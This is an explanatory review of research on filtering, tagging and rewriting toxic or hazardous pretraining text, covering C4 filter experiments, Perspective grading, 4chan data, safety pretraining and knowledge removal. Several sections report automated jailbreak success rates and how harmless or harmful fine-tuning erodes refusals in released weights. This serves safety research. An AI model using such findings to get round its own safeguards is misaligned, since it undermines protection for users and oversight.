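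### Toxic output after filtering C4

To see the effect of removing toxic documents before training, Welbl and colleagues ran the same test on models trained on C4 and on three filtered versions of it. The table also includes their output filter.

| Training text | Share of C4 kept | No prompt | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 100% | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| Threshold 0.2 | 85% | 9% | 28% | 63% |
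| Threshold 0.1 | 57% | 11% | 20% | 56% |
| Threshold 0.05 | 22% | 4% | 17% | 41% |
| All of C4, with output filter | 100% | 1% | 5% | 31% |
| Threshold 0.2, with output filter | 85% | 1% | 2% | 16% |
| Threshold 0.05, with output filter | 22% | 1% | 1% | 8% |

The mildest filter, which removed 15% of C4, lowered the figure for toxic prompts by 24 percentage points. Removing another 63% of C4 lowered the figure by only 22 more points.

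The output filter alone did better than the strictest training filter in every column, and it left the corpus intact. If people will run a model only through the developer's own service, these results favour an output filter, perhaps combined with mild filtering of the training text. A developer who releases the model's weights can rely only on the methods in the first four rows, because users can run the model without the output filter.

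The test itself produced some of the remaining measured toxicity. Stopping after 20 tokens can cut "assistant" to its first three letters, which Perspective may score as an insult. When Welbl and colleagues allowed up to 100 tokens and dropped unfinished sentences, the toxicity figure on toxic prompts for the model trained with the strictest filter fell from 41% to 24%. The unfiltered model's figure barely changed, at 86%.

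### Lost accuracy and lost coverage

Welbl and colleagues also measured each model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A lower loss means the model predicts the text better. They also used LAMBADA, a test of whether a model can use information from much earlier in a passage.

| Training text | Loss on text scoring below 0.1 | Loss on text scoring 0.5 or more | LAMBADA accuracy |
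|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 2.30 | 2.62 | 50.1% |
| Threshold 0.2 | 2.33 | 3.16 | 48.5% |
| Threshold 0.1 | 2.32 | 3.28 | 43.9% |
| Threshold 0.05 | 2.47 | 3.52 | 34.9% |
| All of C4, model under a third of the size | 2.55 | 2.91 | 41.9% |

The strictest filter raised loss by 0.90 on toxic text, which means the model gave the correct next token about 59% less probability on average. On the least toxic text, loss rose by 0.17, which means about 16% less probability. The filter is largely meant to make the model worse at predicting toxic text, but worse prediction of ordinary text is an unwanted side effect, which was very small with the mildest filter. On LAMBADA, the model with the strictest filter did worse than an unfiltered model less than a third of its size.

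Human raters found the filtered models' continuations about as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with the prompt as the unfiltered model's, with differences of at most 4%.

Filtering raised the model's loss more on text by or about some groups of people than others. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, loss rose more for the sentences about women. Among sentences about ethnic groups, those about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest rise after it. Loss was already much higher on tweets in African American English than on tweets in white-aligned English (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap. A model with these gaps will probably be less useful to people who write in that dialect or ask about those groups.

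With the output filter, loss rose by only 0.09 to 0.13 for every group, but this is weak evidence that the filter treated them equally. Welbl and colleagues proved that if an output filter lets each text through with a probability of at least ε, it can't raise the loss per token by more than

−ln(ε) / n

where n is the length of the text in tokens. A filter that blocked 99% of texts mentioning an actress could therefore raise the loss on a 100-token text by at most 4.6/100, or 0.046. Large gaps in loss reveal a bias, but small ones don't rule it out.

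In a 2026 audit, Stranisci and colleagues confirmed that filters remove text about some groups more often than text about others. They did not train a model on the filtered text, so the audit does not show how this affects a model. Which group loses more text also depends on the filter. The two quality filters that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested both removed mentions of men more often than mentions of women. The stricter one removed 45% of mentions of Western men and 33% of mentions of Western women.

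### Filtering for toxicity and filtering for quality

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues compared toxicity filters with quality filters by training 1.5-billion-parameter models on filtered versions of C4 and of the Pile, a corpus assembled from 22 sources. They scored toxicity with Perspective and quality with the classifier Google had used for its PaLM model. That classifier favours pages that resemble Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites.

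The researchers then trained each model further on recognising toxic text, with labelled examples from three datasets, and on answering questions. The last two columns show the change relative to a model trained on all of C4.

| Filter applied to C4 | Share kept | Toxic output, toxic prompts | Toxic output, harmless prompts | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 85% | 42% | 0 | 0 |
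| Toxicity above 0.9 removed | 95% | 81% | 40% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 removed | 86% | 71% | 35% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 removed | 76% | 65% | 30% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 removed | 61% | 55% | 20% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic pages removed | 92% | 88% | 50% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Quality, mildest filter | 91% | 85% | 46% | −0.1% | +2.5% |
| Quality, strictest filter | 46% | 87% | 45% | +1.8% | +0.7% |

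Stronger toxicity filtering reduced toxic output but also made models worse at recognising toxicity, which matters to developers who want to build content classifiers from them. Welbl and colleagues saw a similar effect. A classifier built on their most strictly filtered model had an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.78 for one built on the unfiltered model.

Most of the 5.2% drop came from two test sets of hateful text written to fool classifiers. Scores on these fell by 7 and 9 points, while scores on the other two tests fell by less than 2. The smaller changes in the table are less certain because the researchers trained only one model for each setting. The unfiltered C4 model's score on one recognition test also differs between two sets of results, at 91.2 in one and 93.1 in the other.

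Quality filtering mostly improved recognition, although one caption in the paper gives the opposite result, apparently by mistake. It also increased toxic output. One likely reason is that high-quality text can still be toxic. Books scored among the highest for quality in the Pile but contained the most profanity and sexual content, so a filter that favours book-like pages may keep more of both. Removing books from the Pile reduced toxic output by 6% and question-answering performance by 2.7%. This explanation is incomplete, however, because removing the *highest*-quality pages from C4 also increased toxic output.

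The drop in question-answering performance is the least certain of these results. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have done worse because they had less text to learn from. They did not train a model on a random 61% of C4, which would have helped separate the effect of filtering from the effect of having less text. The quality filters removed up to 54% of the corpus without lowering the average score, so a smaller corpus does not always produce a worse model. Dolma's developers later found that models trained on text filtered more strictly for toxicity generally did better on tests. Whether removing toxic text lowers performance therefore seems to depend on the filter and on how much text is left.

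The benefit of filtering also depends on the corpus. At a threshold of 0.3, filtering reduced toxic output after toxic prompts by 30 points for models trained on C4 but by only 10 for models trained on the Pile, although it removed about 40% of the text in both cases.

Even the same threshold can remove different amounts of the same corpus in different studies. Welbl and colleagues removed 15% of C4 with a threshold of 0.2, while Longpre and colleagues removed 39% with a more lenient threshold of 0.3. The second team used a version of C4 that still included pages containing words from C4's banned-word list, about 21% of the total. But even if all of those pages scored above 0.3, the filter would still have removed about 23% of the other pages. Changes to Perspective between the two studies and differences in how the teams scored long pages may explain some of the difference.

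Longpre and colleagues recommend that developers preserve a model's ability during pretraining to recognise toxicity, and reduce its toxic output later. Whether this works depends on post-training. Other researchers have since tested the approach by adding toxic text to the pretraining corpus.

### Grading with the classifier that filtered the text

Both teams used Perspective to filter the training text and to grade the output. Welbl and colleagues chose it as their training filter because it most closely matched the score they would measure. Gehman and colleagues used its scores to choose the documents for further training.

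Using Perspective both to filter the corpus and to score the model's output can make a filter look better than it is. Perspective will miss politely worded hate in the output, just as it does in the corpus. If it wrongly flags harmless text about gay people, the filter removes that text and the model writes less of it, so the toxicity score falls even though the removed text wasn't toxic.

Welbl and colleagues checked their results with human raters. For each method, at least three people read each of 300 continuations and judged whether it added to the toxicity of the prompt. The average human rating fell along with Perspective's score, so filtering reduced toxic output rather than just teaching the models to avoid words that Perspective scores as toxic.

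However, after strong filtering, most of the continuations that Perspective scored as likely to be toxic were false alarms, according to the raters. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the most strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, compared with 4.1% of the unfiltered model's.

When toxic output becomes rare, we would expect false alarms to make up a larger share of flagged text, for the same reason that a filter's precision falls at a low base rate. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of toxic continuations and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones.

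| | Truly toxic | Flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 5% | 4.5% | 89% |
| After filtering | 0.25% | 0.7% | 29% |

Toxic output has fallen to a twentieth of its former level, but the automatic score has fallen only to about a sixth. An automatic score can therefore understate the improvement when toxic output is very low. Filtering further to lower the score would mostly remove harmless text.

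Perspective can also mislead in comparisons between groups. After the strictest filtering, Perspective rated at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of tweets in African American English, compared with 14% of those in white-aligned English. Human raters found little toxicity in either case, with average scores of 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each average comes from only 100 samples, so the small difference between them is not meaningful.

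Perspective was designed for comments written by people, so using it on a model's output adds another source of error. *RealToxicityPrompts* reports that three of its researchers agreed with 88% of Perspective's verdicts on web documents but only 80% of those on text by GPT-2.

Grading a model's output with a different classifier from the one used for filtering helps only if the two make different mistakes. On the strictest model's output, Perspective's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.30, compared with 0.54 for a classifier that Welbl and colleagues had trained separately. But newer classifiers from other organisations may still make the same errors as older ones. In the 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues, two of the three output filters agreed moderately with C4's word list (both kappas about 0.50) and only weakly with Dolma's classifier. Some of that agreement is probably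 correct, since the list does catch pornography, but these two filters would still be unreliable for grading a model trained on text that the word list had filtered.

The safest way to check a filter's effect is to have people rate output from the filtered and unfiltered models without knowing which model produced it. Researchers will need other graders anyway once Jigsaw closes Perspective.

### Why Meta left toxic text in Llama 2's training data

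Meta chose not to remove toxic text from Llama 2's training data. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that Meta wanted the base model to be useful for more tasks, including detecting hate speech, and wanted to avoid accidentally filtering out some demographic groups. The experiments by Welbl and colleagues and by Longpre and colleagues support both reasons. The survey *Understanding LLMs* (2024) reports that Meta also found the unfiltered base model needed fewer post-training examples to become reasonably safe.

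Meta also believed there was little toxic text to remove. Its classifier gave only about 0.2% of the English documents a score of 0.5 or more. This may be an underestimate. Meta built the classifier from HateBERT, which found only 29% of toxic web pages when Mendu and colleagues tested it without further training. Meta's version may have done better because Meta had trained it further on ToxiGen, a dataset of subtle hate speech. But Meta also used ToxiGen to measure the model's toxic output, which creates the same kind of circularity as with Perspective.

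Llama 2 did not beat other models on toxicity, and Meta suggests that its decision not to filter the training data aggressively may be the reason. The 7-billion-parameter model was less toxic than its predecessor, but toxicity increased in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. Meta warned that anyone deploying a base model would need to add further safety measures.

*Toxicity of the Commons* reports that Meta removed pages from blacklisted websites when preparing the Llama 3 corpus. Stranisci and Hardmeier write that Meta detected toxic text in that corpus but did not remove it. Both accounts can be true if Meta dropped the blacklisted sites but kept toxic pages from other sites.

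### How a model can write what it never read

Even models trained on the most strictly filtered data sometimes wrote toxic text. One reason is that a language model can recombine the words and sentence patterns it learns. Suppose a corpus contains "The mice are back, so we should poison them" and "The neighbours are back". Neither sentence is hateful or threatening, but a model could combine them to suggest poisoning the neighbours. A filter that judges one document at a time cannot prevent this, because the harm arises only when the model combines harmless text.

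A prompt can make such combinations much more likely. A base model continues a text in the same style, so an abusive opening supplies the subject, vocabulary and tone. In experiments by Welbl and colleagues, the most strictly filtered model was about ten times as likely to produce toxic text after toxic prompts as without a prompt.

The model also learns from whatever the filter missed. At its measured recall, HarmFormer would leave in C4 roughly 600,000 pages that promote hate or violence. Blocking known sources also misses some harmful text. OpenAI excluded a list of offensive Reddit communities when it collected GPT-2's training data, but Gehman and colleagues found that at least 4,000 documents in the data had also been shared in a white nationalist community that Reddit later banned.

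A good filter is designed to leave some hateful language in. News reports that quote a slur and histories that reprint propaganda belong in OpenAI's level 0, and a model can learn the quoted words from them. Removing these texts too would reduce the risk further, but the model would learn less about hatred and violence as subjects.

Experiments on text can't easily separate these causes, because researchers can't be sure that a filtered corpus contains no toxic text at all.

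### Evidence from image models

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them for image-generating models. They trained versions of the same model on about 8 million captioned images, most made by other image models, and varied the share a classifier had labelled unsafe. They then gave each version 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 designed to produce unsafe images, such as violent or sexual ones.

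| Unsafe images in the training data | Unsafe output, all prompts | Safe prompts | Unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

Adding unsafe images to the training data increased the model's unsafe output, but only for unsafe prompts. When trained with no images labelled unsafe, the model still produced unsafe output for 18.3% of those prompts.

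Unsafe images missed by the filter do not seem to explain this. When Friedrich and colleagues kept only images that four classifiers all labelled safe, the overall share of unsafe output fell only from 16.6% to 13.6%. It rose to 23.1% when they used real photographs and other web images instead of synthetic ones, again with none labelled unsafe. They conclude that the model can assemble unsafe images from safe parts. They reached this conclusion mainly by ruling out other explanations and did not observe the process directly.

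The result is weaker evidence about text for two reasons. First, the image model used a separate, ready-made text encoder to interpret prompts, and the researchers did not filter the encoder's training data. When they used an encoder trained to suppress unsafe concepts, unsafe output fell to 9.6%. A language model has no such separate encoder. Second, the classifier may have misjudged some harmless images as unsafe. The four classifiers' estimates for the model trained on no unsafe images ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%, although all four ranked the models trained on 0%, 1.2% and 5% unsafe images in the same order.

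The share of unsafe images mattered more than the number. With 96,000 unsafe images in a training set of a million, 26.2% of the output was unsafe. With the same 96,000 in a set of 8 million, 20.6% was unsafe. If text works the same way, a developer needs to know both the number of toxic pages left in a corpus and the size of the corpus to judge the risk.

Unlike the strict text filters, the image filter had no measurable effect on output quality, but it removed only 1.2% of the images, while the strictest text filter removed 78% of C4. It also worked much better for some categories than others. Nudity and sexual content in the output rose consistently with the share of unsafe training images, while hate and self-harm showed no clear pattern. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model must see examples of explicit content to draw it well, but that an image can be hateful because of how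 it combines ordinary things. The same may be true of text.

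## What remains after post-training, and when to tag or rewrite text instead of removing it

Most people use post-trained language models, but the experiments on filtered versions of C4 measured base models. Post-training might reduce toxic output so much that filtering the training data adds nothing. It might also work less well on a model that has seen little toxic text, in which case filtering would make the finished model worse. Some evidence suggests that filtering has this second effect for hateful language and harmful requests. Filters that remove a body of factual knowledge seem to have longer-lasting effects.

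### Adding text from 4chan

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pretrained a series of one-billion-parameter models on C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abusive posts. They kept the amount of ordinary text from C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained each version twice and then tried several ways of making it less toxic.

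The methods tried included supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and preference training, which shows it pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one. Another was steering, which shifts the model's internal activations while it writes, without changing its weights. The simplest method was an instruction in the prompt to be respectful.

The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one trained with 10% 4chan text. Perspective scored each model's continuations of 3,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* and 3,000 from ToxiGen, which contains harmless and hateful statements about 13 groups. Scores run from 0 to 100. The last two columns give the loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

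| Treatment | ToxiGen, C4 only | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
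| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without treatment, the 4chan text made the model more toxic. After preference training, however, the model with 4chan text was less toxic than the C4-only model, scoring 27.5 on ToxiGen against 38.9. Adding more 4chan text brought little further improvement. After the same training, the score was 26.9 with 15% 4chan text and 29.3 with 20%.

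The advantage was much smaller with supervised fine-tuning, less than two points on ToxiGen. Strong steering gave the lowest scores but damaged the model's writing. Loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which means the model gave the correct next token about 46% less probability on average.

Steering makes a model less fluent, so the fairest comparison is between models with a similar loss, such as the C4-only model under strong steering (2.88) and the 4chan model under medium steering (2.85). Of these two, the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen, at 8.2 against 19.8, but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts, at 14.3 against 13.3. The 4chan model's advantage was clearer with weak steering. It was then no more toxic on either test than the C4-only model was with medium steering, and its loss was lower.

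### Why examples of abuse might help

The explanation that Li and colleagues propose concerns how a model stores concepts. A concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of the model's internal activations. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. The researchers measure the overlap, or entanglement, of concept *i* as

E(i) = the largest value of |v(i) · v(j)| over all other concepts j

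where each v is a vector of length 1. The result is 0 if the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies on the same line as another.

Suppose the directions for toxicity and informal speech have an overlap of 0.8. Subtracting one unit of toxicity then also subtracts 0.8 units of informality, and the model starts to write stiffly. With an overlap of 0.2, the same correction would do much less harm.

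Li and colleagues tested the idea on a tiny model that had to store 12 patterns in four dimensions. A pattern that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the rest, but its entanglement fell sharply as its share of the data grew. They also trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic text from the activations of single attention heads, which are small components of the language models. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model trained on 25% 4chan text than in the C4-only model. More heads also reached high accuracy, which matters because steering used only 30 of the model's 384 heads.

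This is suggestive, but another possible explanation is that 4chan posts have a recognisable style, so the model may have learned to treat them as a separate kind of text that is easy to suppress. Abuse scattered across ordinary web pages might not be as easy to separate, so adding it might not help.

The result is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. The models were trained on at most 26 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of what a current commercial model is trained on. Preference training barely changed the C4-only model, and more thorough post-training might close the gap. All the toxicity scores came from Perspective, which has known blind spots. The experiment also added toxic text to C4 instead of removing any, so it doesn't show that a mild filter, which leaves some abuse in the corpus, makes post-training harder.

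Evidence on deliberate attacks is also limited. Without steering, an automated attack on 200 harmful requests succeeded 80% of the time against the C4-only model and 82% against the 4chan model. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%. This gap between the two models is only 15 requests and could be due to chance.

Developers who release a model's weights have another reason to be cautious, since anyone who downloads the untreated base model gets the version that scored 49.5.

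### Training only on the safest text

Maini and colleagues studied compliance with harmful requests rather than rude or hateful language. They used language models to score web pages for safety from 0 (safe) to 5, then pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of pages. They gave every model the same kind of post-training, which included examples of refusals.

Right after post-training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request in four standard tests. The researchers then fine-tuned them on school maths problems and ran the tests again. Fine-tuning on material unrelated to safety, such as these problems, can accidentally weaken refusals. The table shows each model's attack success rate after the maths training, which is the share of harmful requests the model complied with.

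| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten versions of pages scoring 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on pages scoring 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral explanations | 20.0% |
| All of these, plus tags and guided decoding | About 8% |

Training on only the safest pages made the model five points more likely to comply. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model with no experience of unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Another explanation is that the filter removed every page with a score of 1 or more, including pages with only mild risks, so the model also lost a lot of ordinary text on sensitive subjects. A developer who removes only the worst pages might not see the same effect.

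The improvements lower in the table came from adding text. The refusals were conversations in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely declines and explains why. The moral explanations turned the same material into articles like those on an educational website. Both resemble the behaviour the tests measure, so it isn't surprising that they helped. Their effect still had to last through the maths training, though, and using similar examples only in post-training did not protect the ordinary model.

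Before post-training, the safety-pretrained model already complied less often than the ordinary base model when asked to complete harmful prompts (11% of the time compared with 44%).

On standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the safety-pretrained model did about as well as one trained on raw web text. The paper is inconsistent about whether the model refuses too much. The introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness, but the results section reports no such loss on 300 harmless questions about sensitive topics.

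O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran further attacks on models from the same project and found that versions trained on filtered text did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The 20.0% and 8% figures are therefore evidence only about accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning, and a determined attacker could do more damage.

### What rewriting keeps and loses

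Rewriting is meant to keep the facts on a harmful page and drop the harmful wording. Maini and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to produce 100 billion tokens of rewritten text in 12 formats, such as podcasts and classroom lessons. They wanted a model trained on this text to learn about events like the Holocaust and how terrible they were.

The paper's own example shows how rewriting can go wrong. The original page has a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. It says that the victims were Black and that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The rewritten version is a conversation between a child and a parent. The part printed in the paper explains that lynching was connected to racism but leaves out Duluth, the year and the souvenir trade. It also mentions trees, which are not in the caption.

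This page didn't need rewriting because it is a neutral account of violence. It would be V0 in OpenAI's taxonomy and Topical in Microsoft's, so a filter that applied either scheme correctly would have kept it unchanged. Rewriting makes more sense for pages that combine useful facts with real abuse.

*Generative Data Refinement* (2025) describes a test of rewriting on 100,000 pairs of messages from 4chan's political board. The researchers had Gemini rewrite the messages to remove the toxicity and keep any useful knowledge, then measured the result with Perspective. Perspective could miss contempt that survives in politer words, so a developer should also have people read a sample.

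Rewriting can also erase the way people write. Filters wrongly flag a lot of text in African American English, and if a model turns that text into a classroom lesson, the dialect is lost even if the facts are kept. Speakers of the dialect are then represented in the corpus about as poorly as if the text had been removed.

### How tags work

With tagging, the developer leaves harmful text in the corpus and marks it, so that the model learns which text is harmful as well as what it contains. *Steerable by Design* (2026) gives a simple account of why this could help. Suppose a corpus mixes several kinds of text, and call the kind *s*. A model without tags has to guess the kind from what it has read so far:

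p(next word | text so far) = sum over s of p(next word | text so far, s) × p(s | text so far)

The last term depends on whoever wrote the text so far. Suppose a slur has a 5% chance of coming next in abusive text and a 0.01% chance in civil text. After a polite opening, the model might estimate a 1% chance that the text is abusive, which gives the slur a probability of about 0.06%. After an abusive opening, that estimate might be 90%, which raises the slur's probability to about 4.5%. If the developer specifies that the text is civil, the model doesn't need this estimate, and the slur's probability stays at 0.01%.

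The benefit is smaller in practice because civil text also quotes abuse, and a quotation is more likely after an abusive opening. Li and colleagues also tested two early tagging schemes, with mixed results. One put each passage's Perspective score in front of it, and the other put a sentence there labelling it toxic or non-toxic. When the prompt asked for non-toxic text, ToxiGen scores fell from 41.4 to 22.0 with the first scheme and 19.0 with the second. On *RealToxicityPrompts*, they fell only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1.

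Maini and colleagues used a single marker for potentially unsafe content. They inserted it at random places in every harmful passage, at 5% of the positions, and never in safe text. They also tried 3% and 10%, but 5% worked best. When the finished model writes, a procedure called Safe Beam Search uses the marker as a warning:

1. The model proposes several ways to continue the text.
2. For each one, the program checks how likely the model is to produce the marker next.
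3. It discards the half with the highest probabilities.
4. It keeps the most fluent of the rest and repeats the process.

This is the guided decoding in the last row of the table. The model filters its own output using what it learned during pretraining about harmful text.

When the researchers introduced the marker only in fine-tuning, the attack success rate after the maths training was about 30% instead of 8%. That model had standard pretraining, apparently without the rewritten text and refusals, so the marker's timing probably explains only part of the difference.

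People who run a downloaded model can leave out guided decoding, as they can any output filter. *Steerable by Design* supplies the label through a separate part of the model, so text in the prompt cannot change it. That should help against abusive prompts, but someone who controls the model can still change the label.

### When in pretraining to intervene

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, varied when the rewritten text, refusals and tags first appeared. The models trained on 600 billion tokens and saw only safe text until the new material began, which was at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never.

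With ordinary decoding, the base models were safest when the material started at 20% or 60%, and the model that saw only safe text throughout was the least safe. This agrees with the earlier result that training on only the safest pages backfired, although the two studies share most of their data and methods. After fine-tuning on maths, a start at about 20% worked best. With guided decoding, starting at the beginning was best both before and after fine-tuning, probably because the model had more time to learn what the tag meant. Against a stronger automated attack, however, guided decoding did better when the material started at 20% or 60%.

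The model trained only on safe text also answered fewer trivia questions correctly: 6.0%, compared with 12.7% for the model whose training included the rewritten text from the start. Its average over seven tests was only about one point lower, so the loss was mostly in factual recall.

A model that starts later also sees less of the new material, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of timing and quantity. The researchers point out that more material did not consistently make a model safer, which suggests that timing matters as well.

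Even a small amount of safety text at the end of pretraining can help. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares models that saw either ordinary web text or safety text in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, then had the same post-training. On three tests of how much their refusals eroded, the models given safety text scored lower, which is better: 7.2 against 11.8, 28.0 against 35.3, and 35.7 against 51.2. A single pass through the 219 million tokens of safety text achieved most of this improvement. A developer who lacks the resources to filter or rewrite a whole corpus could therefore start with the last part of it.

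### Filtering out a body of knowledge

Filtering has worked much better for keeping technical knowledge out of models. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. They used a keyword list that flagged about 8% of the documents. One version of the filter removed all the flagged documents. In another, a classifier reviewed those from the last stage of pretraining and restored many of them. The classifier's training data included relevant documents and ordinary biology papers that experts had labelled.

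The filtered models scored near chance on questions about the subject when they had to complete an answer without seeing a list of options. On other subjects, they did about as well as the unfiltered model. After fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, they still scored lower on the filtered subject than the unfiltered model. Safeguards from post-training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training, while the effect of filtering lasted for 10,000 steps.

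A crude keyword list did little damage here, although C4's word list removed a great deal of harmless text. The results probably differed because specialist biology terms seldom appear in recipes or novels, while the words in hateful and sexual text appear in many kinds of writing.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them. When they removed whole documents, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. When they removed only the words and phrases, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Both methods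 were more effective on larger models.

Removing whole documents is probably less effective because short medical passages remain in documents about other subjects. Rathi and Radford cite the example of GPT-2, which learned some French from phrases quoted in English pages.

Later results are less encouraging. *DETER* (2026) reports that a model trained without medical documents caught up with an unfiltered one after reading 100,000 tokens of medical articles, about the length of a novel. That is a three-thousandth of what the models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood, but the two tests measured different things. *DETER* measured how well a model predicts medical articles, which depends partly on their style and vocabulary, while *Deep Ignorance* used questions that require particular facts. Adding a step that trained the *DETER* model against predicting medical text raised the amount needed to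 catch up to about 2.1 million tokens, which is still small.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using what it reads in a prompt. The filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. O'Brien (2026), who co-led that project, has since written that the paper may have given "a too rosy picture" of filtering, and that filtering alone is not enough to make a model's weights safe to release.

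### Why facts differ from a manner of speaking

O'Brien and colleagues tried to reconcile their results with those of Li and colleagues and Maini and colleagues. They suggest that filtering works on knowledge because that knowledge is precise and comes from few documents. A model that has never read a particular laboratory finding can't easily guess it. Toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests are tendencies that don't depend on precise information, so a model can still build an insult from words it learned in harmless text.

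Like the passages that O'Brien and colleagues gave their models, the abusive openings in *RealToxicityPrompts* supply what the filter removed. One sentence is enough to do this for hate, but a prompt on a technical subject has to contain the relevant facts, which may take up a lot of text and be hard to find.

Refusal is also harder to teach after filtering hate speech than after filtering medical text. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more of the other questions. The task was easy for it because it only had to notice the medical words, which were unfamiliar. A model that has read little hate speech still knows all the words in a hateful sentence from other contexts, so to refuse, it has to recognise what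 they mean together.

This explanation doesn't cover Rathi and Radford's results for whole documents. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Removing knowledge can therefore also make refusals harder to teach, depending on how the developer removes it.

The breadth of the filtered material may also matter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that filtering gives durable protection when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets toxicity, refusals or niche scientific topics. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, similarly write that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. If filtering fails for niche facts, the difference between facts and tendencies can't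 fully explain when it works. The most direct test would be to use the same filtering method on both hate speech and a technical subject in otherwise identical models, but none of these papers describes doing this.

Violent, hateful and sexual text probably teaches a model both tendencies and facts. Contempt for a group is a tendency, while the meaning of a coded slur and the slogans of an extremist movement are facts that a model can't use unprompted if it has never seen them. Explicit sexual description may also depend more on examples than insults do, as seemed to be the case in the image models that Friedrich and colleagues trained. No comparable experiment on text has tested the categories separately.

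Policy documents don't always distinguish between filtering hazardous knowledge and filtering hate speech. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences available, though not a complete one, and says it doesn't reduce performance on unrelated tasks. That is a fair account of the research on hazardous knowledge, but developers shouldn't expect a hate speech filter to be as durable.

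### Removing or masking single words

Token-level filtering could suit hateful text in news reports, though Rathi and Radford tested it only on medicine. They used one version that replaces the unwanted words with a blank marker, and another, called loss masking, that keeps the words in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them. A model could then learn from a report that quotes a slur what happened and how people reacted, without being trained to produce the slur.

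A filter that removes individual tokens doesn't need token-level labels. A classifier trained on document or sentence labels was only slightly worse at identifying medical tokens than one trained on token labels. If this holds for hate speech, annotators could keep labelling whole passages. However, when the researchers flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They could compensate by lowering the threshold, but that removed more harmless text.

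*IF-GUIDE* (2025) applies a related idea to toxicity. It estimates how much each training token contributes to a model's toxic output, then suppresses the influence of the tokens that contribute most during training. This reduced toxicity by up to ten times compared with an untreated model, and up to three times compared with methods such as preference training. The method doesn't need human preference data, but someone still has to define toxic output first.

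### Choosing between the methods

The methods differ in what annotators have to label and in what the finished model has learned.

| Method | What it needs from human labels | What it leaves in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Removing text | Examples of harmful text and of harmless text that resembles it, plus checks on removed pages | Whatever the filter missed, and less ability to recognise abuse |
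| Tagging | The same examples, plus checks on tagged pages | All the harmful text, linked to a warning |
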